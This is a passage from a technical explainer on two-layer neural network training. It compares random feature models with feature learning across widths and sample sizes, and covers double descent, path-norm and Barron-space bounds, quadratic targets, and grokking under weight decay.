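| 200 | 0% | about 0.00001 | about 1, but very variable |
| 400 | 0% | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| 2,000 | 0% | 5 | 0.007 |

At m = 2,000, every part of the error halves within about 0.15 units of time and the outer weights end up tiny, so each neuron has too little time and too little outer weight to turn. At m = 9, by contrast, nearly all the error is permanent.

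The row for m = 200 shows why the width has to exceed the sample size by a clear margin before this model guarantees frozen features. The random feature model can fit the data exactly at this width, but the slowest part of the error takes tens of thousands of time units to halve, and the outer weights grow large in the meantime. Both effects make it easier for the neurons to turn.

Real targets shift the crossover the other way, because they mostly lie along directions that random features fit well. Suppose the target is a single ReLU neuron and the inputs are uniform on the unit sphere in 19 dimensions. The constant and linear parts make up about 83% of the target's mean square but span only 20 of the residual vector's 200 dimensions. If we treat the rest of the target as random, 30 features leave more than 16% of the mean square unexplained, while 150 features leave only about 5%. A network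 with fewer neurons than training points may therefore have little error left to change the directions of its neurons.

### Runs with finite data

Ma and colleagues trained networks of two widths on 200 points in 20 dimensions. The network with 2,000 neurons did not visibly separate from the random feature model. The network with 9 neurons did, and only a few of its neurons became active, as in the runs with unlimited data.

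The wide run is far outside the range of any proof. Even in the easier case β = 0, the proof for the whole of training would require at least eight billion neurons here. The paper also reports the width inconsistently. The text gives it as 0.5n², which would be 20,000 neurons, but the caption gives m = 2,000 and n = 200, which corresponds to 0.05n². Both widths are well above the number of training points, so the qualitative result does not depend on which is right, but this run is not good evidence that the crossover scales as n².

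At m = 9 and d = 20 the network has 9 × 21 = 189 weights, slightly fewer than the number of training points, so it is too small to fit arbitrary data even with all its weights trained. Separation can also occur in networks with more weights than training points, as another pair of runs by Ma and colleagues shows. With n = 200 and d = 19, a network of 30 neurons still separated from the random feature model, with its neurons dividing into groups, while one of 150 neurons behaved like a random feature model. The two networks have 600 and 3,000 weights, so both are over-parameterised when we count every weight. Both also have fewer neurons than training points, so neither random feature model could fit arbitrary targets.

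The behaviour therefore changes between these widths, where the full network has more weights than it needs to fit the data but the random feature model has too few features to fit it. The estimate above makes this plausible, because going from 30 to 150 features removes most of the error that could turn the neurons. But it cannot locate the crossover, because it doesn't account for training time, and even a small residual can eventually turn a neuron.

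Ma and colleagues also varied both the width and the sample size and mapped where each behaviour occurs. Network-like behaviour extends from the under-parameterised range into the mildly over-parameterised one, where it gives way to random-feature-like behaviour. They acknowledge that their criterion for sorting the runs is subjective. A different criterion could move the boundary, so the map is much better evidence for the existence and rough position of a transition than for any formula for the critical width. The map also doesn't apply to the mean-field scaling, under which they saw no comparable change of behaviour as they varied the width.

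### Test error at three widths

A network that never separates from the random feature model may still fit its training data perfectly, but it does worse on new data. E and colleagues illustrate this with runs using 4, 50 and 1,000 neurons, where the target was a single ReLU neuron.

The narrowest network, with 4 neurons, had the lowest test error. It has only 44 weights for 50 training points, but it fits them because the target needs only one neuron. With 50 neurons, the network did slightly better than the random feature model on new points, but with 1,000 it did no better than the random feature model.

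E and colleagues also trained networks of many widths until the training error fell below 0.00001, then compared their test errors with those of networks trained with a penalty on large weights. At small widths, both kinds of network had a low test error. At very large widths, the networks without the penalty no longer generalised well. This difference did not show in the training error, because all these networks fitted the training data almost equally well.

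This target suits a narrow network. A network of width 4 would do poorly on a target that needs many neurons, and E and colleagues attribute the success of that run to their choice of target.

### What the path norm measures

The penalty in that experiment used the path norm,

Σ_k |a_k| ‖b_k‖.

The path norm adds up the strengths of all the neurons, and doubling b_k while halving a_k leaves it unchanged. Bounds on the gap between training and test error grow with the path norm, but not directly with the number of neurons. A very wide network can therefore generalise well in principle if its path norm stays small.

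The path norm stays small when the neurons align with x₁. A single neuron represents the target σ(x₁) with path norm 1. The target's linear part is x₁/2, which two aligned neurons can produce as ½σ(x₁) − ½σ(−x₁), also with path norm 1. If x₁/2 is instead built from a very large number of random features, using the outer weights with the smallest sum of squares, each outer weight is proportional to the cosine between its neuron and the first coordinate. The path norm is then 2.6 in 10 dimensions and 8.0 in 100. It is larger because most random neurons are almost at right angles to x₁, so their contributions mostly cancel in the output, while the path norm adds their magnitudes. Representing the finer parts of the target with random features requires an even larger path norm.

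Separation can reduce this disadvantage because a few neurons turn towards the target while the rest fade. Ma and colleagues suggest that this process partly explains implicit regularisation, the tendency of training to find simple solutions without an explicit penalty. Their explanation fits the small targets they studied well, but a network too wide to separate does not get this benefit.

### The peak near m = n

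In the random-matrix table, the outer weights are largest at m = n. Large outer weights whose contributions nearly cancel to fit the training points usually give poor predictions on new points, so the final test error of a random feature model rises as m approaches n from below and falls again once m exceeds n. Researchers call this pattern double descent.

Ma and colleagues also found a peak near m = n in fully trained two-layer networks, using 100 training points in 10 dimensions, and examined the path norm alongside the test error. They trace the peak to the early phase of training, when the network follows its random feature model. This is a little surprising, because large outer weights and slowly vanishing errors should also make neurons turn. One possible reason is that by the time the neurons turn, the remaining training error mostly reflects quirks of the particular sample, so turning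 to reduce it need not move them towards the target.

The small eigenvalues that cause the peak in test error also delay it, so its height depends on when training stops. In their study of slow deterioration, Ma and colleagues fitted random feature models to 500 images of handwritten zeros and ones, each with 784 pixels. When they computed the limit of gradient descent directly, test error had a high peak at m = 500. After a million steps of actual gradient descent, there was only a very small bump, and the peak became visible only at around 100 million steps.

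The peak is also narrow. In the experiments with 10-dimensional inputs, widths of 0.9n and 1.1n gave much less overfitting than m = n. When the width was half or twice the sample size, the final test error was only a few times the best value reached during training. Ma and colleagues saw no appreciable overfitting at widths of about √n or n².

Their √t bound on the size of the model's output also limits how fast the test error can grow. If the model has root-mean-square error ε at time t₀, then by a later time t the error is at most about

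ε + ‖f*‖ √((t − t₀)/(2d)),

where ‖f*‖ is the root-mean-square size of the target, features are ReLUs in the standard setting, and time has m divided out of the rates. For d = 10 and t − t₀ = 10⁶, the second term is 224 times the size of the target. The test error in the experiment was still low at that time, so the bound has the right shape but explains little of the actual delay. Ma and colleagues say as much: the bound treats all directions alike, whereas a smooth target lies mostly along strong directions and leaves little for the weak ones to amplify.

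Early stopping can therefore avoid the peak, but it cannot improve the random feature model's features, which are the more serious limitation for some targets.

### A limit that early stopping cannot remove

E and colleagues quantify this limitation for a large class of targets called the Barron space. A function is in this space if it is an average of a(b)σ(b·x) over some distribution of directions b, where a(b) has a finite mean square. The Barron norm Q is the smallest root-mean-square value of a(b) over all distributions that can represent the function this way. A single ReLU neuron has norm at most 1, because the distribution can put all its weight on one direction. The random feature model has to use the uniform distribution for every target.

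The argument has four steps.

1. Gradient flow changes the random feature model's output at x by a weighted sum of the residuals. The weights in this sum are the similarities between x and the n training points.
2. At every moment, the learned function is therefore the starting function plus a combination of n fixed functions, one per training point. The training targets affect only the coefficients.
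3. By a theorem of Andrew Barron, no set of n fixed functions can approximate every function of norm at most Q closely. For some target in the class, the root-mean-square error is at least a constant times Q/(d n^(1/d)).
4. Adding the starting function replaces n by n + 1. The bound holds at all times, so no choice of stopping time escapes it.

If the network is wide enough to stay close to its random feature model throughout training, the same bound applies to it, less the small gap between the two models. By contrast, a network that minimises the training loss plus a suitable penalty on the path norm has an error of order Q/√n, up to logarithmic factors, for every target in the class.

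| Training points n | Lower bound, d = 10 | Lower bound, d = 100 | Rate with penalty, 1/√n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.063 | 0.0096 | 0.1 |
| 10,000 | 0.040 | 0.0091 | 0.01 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.025 | 0.0087 | 0.001 |
| 100,000,000 | 0.016 | 0.0083 | 0.0001 |

The table sets Q and all constants to 1 and leaves out the logarithms. In 100 dimensions, a million times more data reduces the lower bound by only 13%, and halving the bound would take about 10³⁰ times more data. This is the curse of dimensionality, in which the amount of data needed for a given improvement grows exponentially with the input dimension. With the penalty, four times more data halves the rate.

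The factor 1/d makes the lower bound small, so it takes many training points for the comparison to show that the penalised network is better. In 100 dimensions, the two rates cross at about 12,000 points, or at roughly half a million if we keep the logarithms and allow a 1% chance of failure. The true crossing point could be elsewhere, because the lower bound has an unspecified constant.

The result is also a worst case. For any set of training inputs, some target in the class is hard, but a particular target may be easy. The penalised network is the one that minimises its objective, and E and colleagues do not prove that gradient descent finds that network.

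None of this applies to a network that has separated. Step 2 fails because the functions the network combines change during training in response to the targets. This removes the obstacle but does not prove that the network performs well. E and colleagues say that their analysis does not rule out better generalisation for gradient descent at other combinations of width, sample size and training time.

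### Quadratic targets, where the gap has a formula

Ghorbani and colleagues calculated the exact benefit of better features for one family of targets. The inputs are standard Gaussian vectors in d dimensions, data are unlimited, and the target is a constant plus xᵀBx, where B is a symmetric matrix with no negative eigenvalues. Each eigenvalue of B measures how strongly the target depends on the direction of the corresponding eigenvector.

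They compare the random feature model, the linear approximation for small movements of the inner weights (the tangent model) and a fully trained network, each with m neurons and a quadratic activation. In the fully trained network, the outer weights stay fixed at 1 and stochastic gradient descent trains the inner weights on fresh samples. Let r be the squared trace of B divided by d times the sum of its squared entries. This number is 1 if all directions matter equally and smaller if a few dominate. As d grows with m/d = ρ fixed, the fractions of the target left unexplained are

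random features: 1 − rρ/(1 + ρ)

tangent model: (1 − ρ)² + rρ(1 − ρ) for ρ below 1, and 0 above

fully trained: the share of the sum of squared eigenvalues of B that lies outside the m largest.

The experiments used d = 450 and drew the eigenvalues of B from an exponential distribution, for which r is about ½. The formulas then give these errors. The extra column is for random features whose directions have a covariance proportional to B, which weights them toward the directions that matter.

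| Neurons m | Random features | Random features matched to B | Tangent model | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 95% | 83% | 86% | 40% |
| 225 | 83% | 50% | 38% | 3% |
| 450 | 75% | 33% | 0% | 0% |
| 4,500 | 55% | 5% | 0% | 0% |

Simulations agreed closely with the predictions. With 45 neurons, the fully trained network finds the 45 most important directions out of 450 and fits the target along them. The tangent model fits the target along the 45 random directions it started with. Ordinary random features do worst because they capture only the average of the eigenvalues, so their error levels off at 50% however many neurons there are per dimension.

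Ghorbani and colleagues prove that stochastic gradient descent reaches the fully trained error, because every point of zero gradient that isn't a global minimum has a direction in which the loss curves downward. They analyze only the end result of training and do not track a network with small outer weights through a random feature phase, so their result gives the size of the separation but not when it occurs. They find the same ordering for classifying points from two Gaussians with different covariances, but there they derive only the lowest error a network could reach, without proving that training reaches it.

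### When separation brings little

Under the same formulas, better features hardly help in some cases. If B is the identity, the target is the squared length of the input plus a constant, so all directions matter equally. With 45 neurons in 450 dimensions, random features leave 91% of the target unexplained and the fully trained network leaves 90%. Training changes the directions of the neurons, but they still cover only one tenth of the dimensions, so the network gains almost nothing. Wider networks gain more. With 225 neurons, the error is 67% for random features and 50% for the trained network, and with 450 neurons it is 50% and zero.

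Someone who knew B could draw better random directions and cut the error at 4,500 neurons from 55% to 5% without training the inner weights (see the column for matched features), but in practice the training is supposed to discover B.

Sometimes the standard random features already suit the target, as they do for the functions covered by the short-time guarantee of E and colleagues. For a fixed target of this kind, the guaranteed rate is 1/m + 1/√n. Its exponents do not depend on the dimension, so there is no curse of dimensionality and much less for separation to improve. A wide network that never separates may be adequate for such a target, and the extra training needed to change the directions of its neurons could fit noise instead.

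### Weight decay keeps a residual alive

In the cases so far, a wide network's features froze because its residual vanished. Weight decay prevents this by leaving a small residual that can keep rotating the neurons' weight vectors, as in Tian's experiment on modular addition.

It also changes the relative speeds of the two layers. Add the terms −νa_k and −νb_k to the two gradient equations, where ν is the strength of the decay. The same calculation that gave the conservation law now gives

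d/dt (‖b_k‖² − a_k²) = −2ν (‖b_k‖² − a_k²).

The difference that kept the inner weights slow now shrinks as exp(−2νt), halving about every 1,700 units of time when ν = 0.0002. On a time scale of 1/ν, each neuron's outer weight and inner vector approach the same size, and the inner weights' speed limit rises to match that of the outer weights. A wide network can therefore begin to learn features long after it has fitted its data.

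This is one explanation of grokking, in which a network's test accuracy rises long after its training accuracy has reached its maximum. Tian's networks, which generalised late only with weight decay, are an example. Each had 2,048 hidden neurons and 2,016 training examples, so by the rule for width it had just enough neurons for random features to fit all the examples.

Tian also derives the strength of the late signal. For small weight decay, the gradient reaching the hidden layer after the outer weights have settled is proportional to the decay and inversely proportional to the width. An infinitely wide network gets no late signal and never learns features, so greater width helps keep a network in the random feature phase even with weight decay. The derivation is approximate because it treats the features as equally strong in every direction, both across neurons and across training points,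 which is strictly possible only when there are as many neurons as training points. Even in a square random matrix, the strengths vary enormously, as the m = 200 row of the random-matrix table shows.

In Tian's analysis, starting the outer weights at zero also removes noise from the early signal to the hidden layer. In experiments with moduli 41, 89 and 127, networks with this start learned features faster. These results suggest that a zero start does not necessarily delay feature learning, even though it keeps a wide network close to its random feature model at first.

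### How long late separation takes

Pracher, de Jong and colleagues (2026), in *A Spectral Theory of Grokking*, drop the assumption that all directions are equally strong. They begin with a network that has just fitted its data and whose tangent kernel is hardly changing. Take one direction in the space of training outputs, along which the target has component y and the kernel has strength Λ. In a two-layer ReLU network, scaling all the weights by c scales the output by c², so weight decay shrinks the output at the rate 2ν. The residual settles where this shrinkage balances the fitting, and the fraction of the target left unfitted is

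2ν/(Λ + 2ν).

The loss here is half the sum of squared residuals, which sets the scale of ν. With ν = 0.001, the network fails to fit 0.2% of the target along a direction of strength 1, 17% along one of strength 0.01 and 95% along one of strength 0.0001. Weight decay therefore leaves the most error along the directions where the current features are weakest. A wider network has a stronger kernel, so it leaves less error, which agrees with Tian's result.

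The leftover error then strengthens the kernel. Pracher and colleagues follow a single direction and assume that its kernel strength grows at a rate c times the residual, for some positive constant c, while weight decay shrinks it at the rate 2ν. Since the residual adjusts quickly, this leaves one slow equation,

dΛ/dt = 2ν [cy/(Λ + 2ν) − Λ].

For weak decay, Λ² approaches cy exponentially at the rate 4ν. The decay hardly changes the final value of Λ, but it does affect how long Λ takes to get there. Starting from near zero, Λ reaches half its final value after about 0.07/ν units of time and 90% of it after about 0.42/ν. To convert these times to training steps, replace ν with the product of learning rate and weight decay. If that product is 0.00001, Λ takes about 7,000 steps to reach half its final value and 42,000 to reach 90%. Halving either the learning rate or the weight decay doubles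 both numbers.

A little decay helps the network generalise, but the direction's equilibrium strength falls as the decay ν grows. Above a critical ν, the direction never becomes strong enough for the network to generalise, and at even larger ν the network cannot fit even the training data.

Pracher and colleagues tested the predictions by training 7,560 two-layer networks on addition modulo 23 for 24,000 steps each, one for every pairing of 84 learning rates with 90 weight decays. When the product of learning rate and weight decay was small, networks memorised the training data but had not generalised by the end of training. Larger products gave grokking, and the step at which test accuracy first reached 10% was inversely proportional to the product, as predicted. Very strong weight decay or very large learning rates led to failure. A grid of 1,890 small transformers showed a similar layout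 of outcomes and the same inverse relationship between the product and the timing, although transformers violate the scaling assumption.

The timing law is weaker evidence for feature learning than it looks, because linear models with fixed features can grok too, with the same dependence on learning rate and weight decay, as Pracher and colleagues point out. A random feature model trained with weight decay could therefore show a late rise in test accuracy without any change in its features. The boundaries in the map of outcomes also contain constants fitted to the runs, so comparing them with the data tests only the shape of the boundaries, not the size of the predicted effect.

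Measurements of the kernel are more informative. In a network trained on addition modulo 97, Pracher and colleagues averaged the tangent kernel over examples with the same answer and normalised it to remove changes in overall size. Between steps 3,000 and 20,000, it developed increasingly clear periodic patterns suited to modular addition, although training accuracy had already levelled off for much of that time. A model with frozen inner weights has a constant kernel, so it could not have produced this change. However, the researchers did not train such a model from the same starting weights, so the run shows that features changed late but not when the network's function diverged from that of its random feature model.
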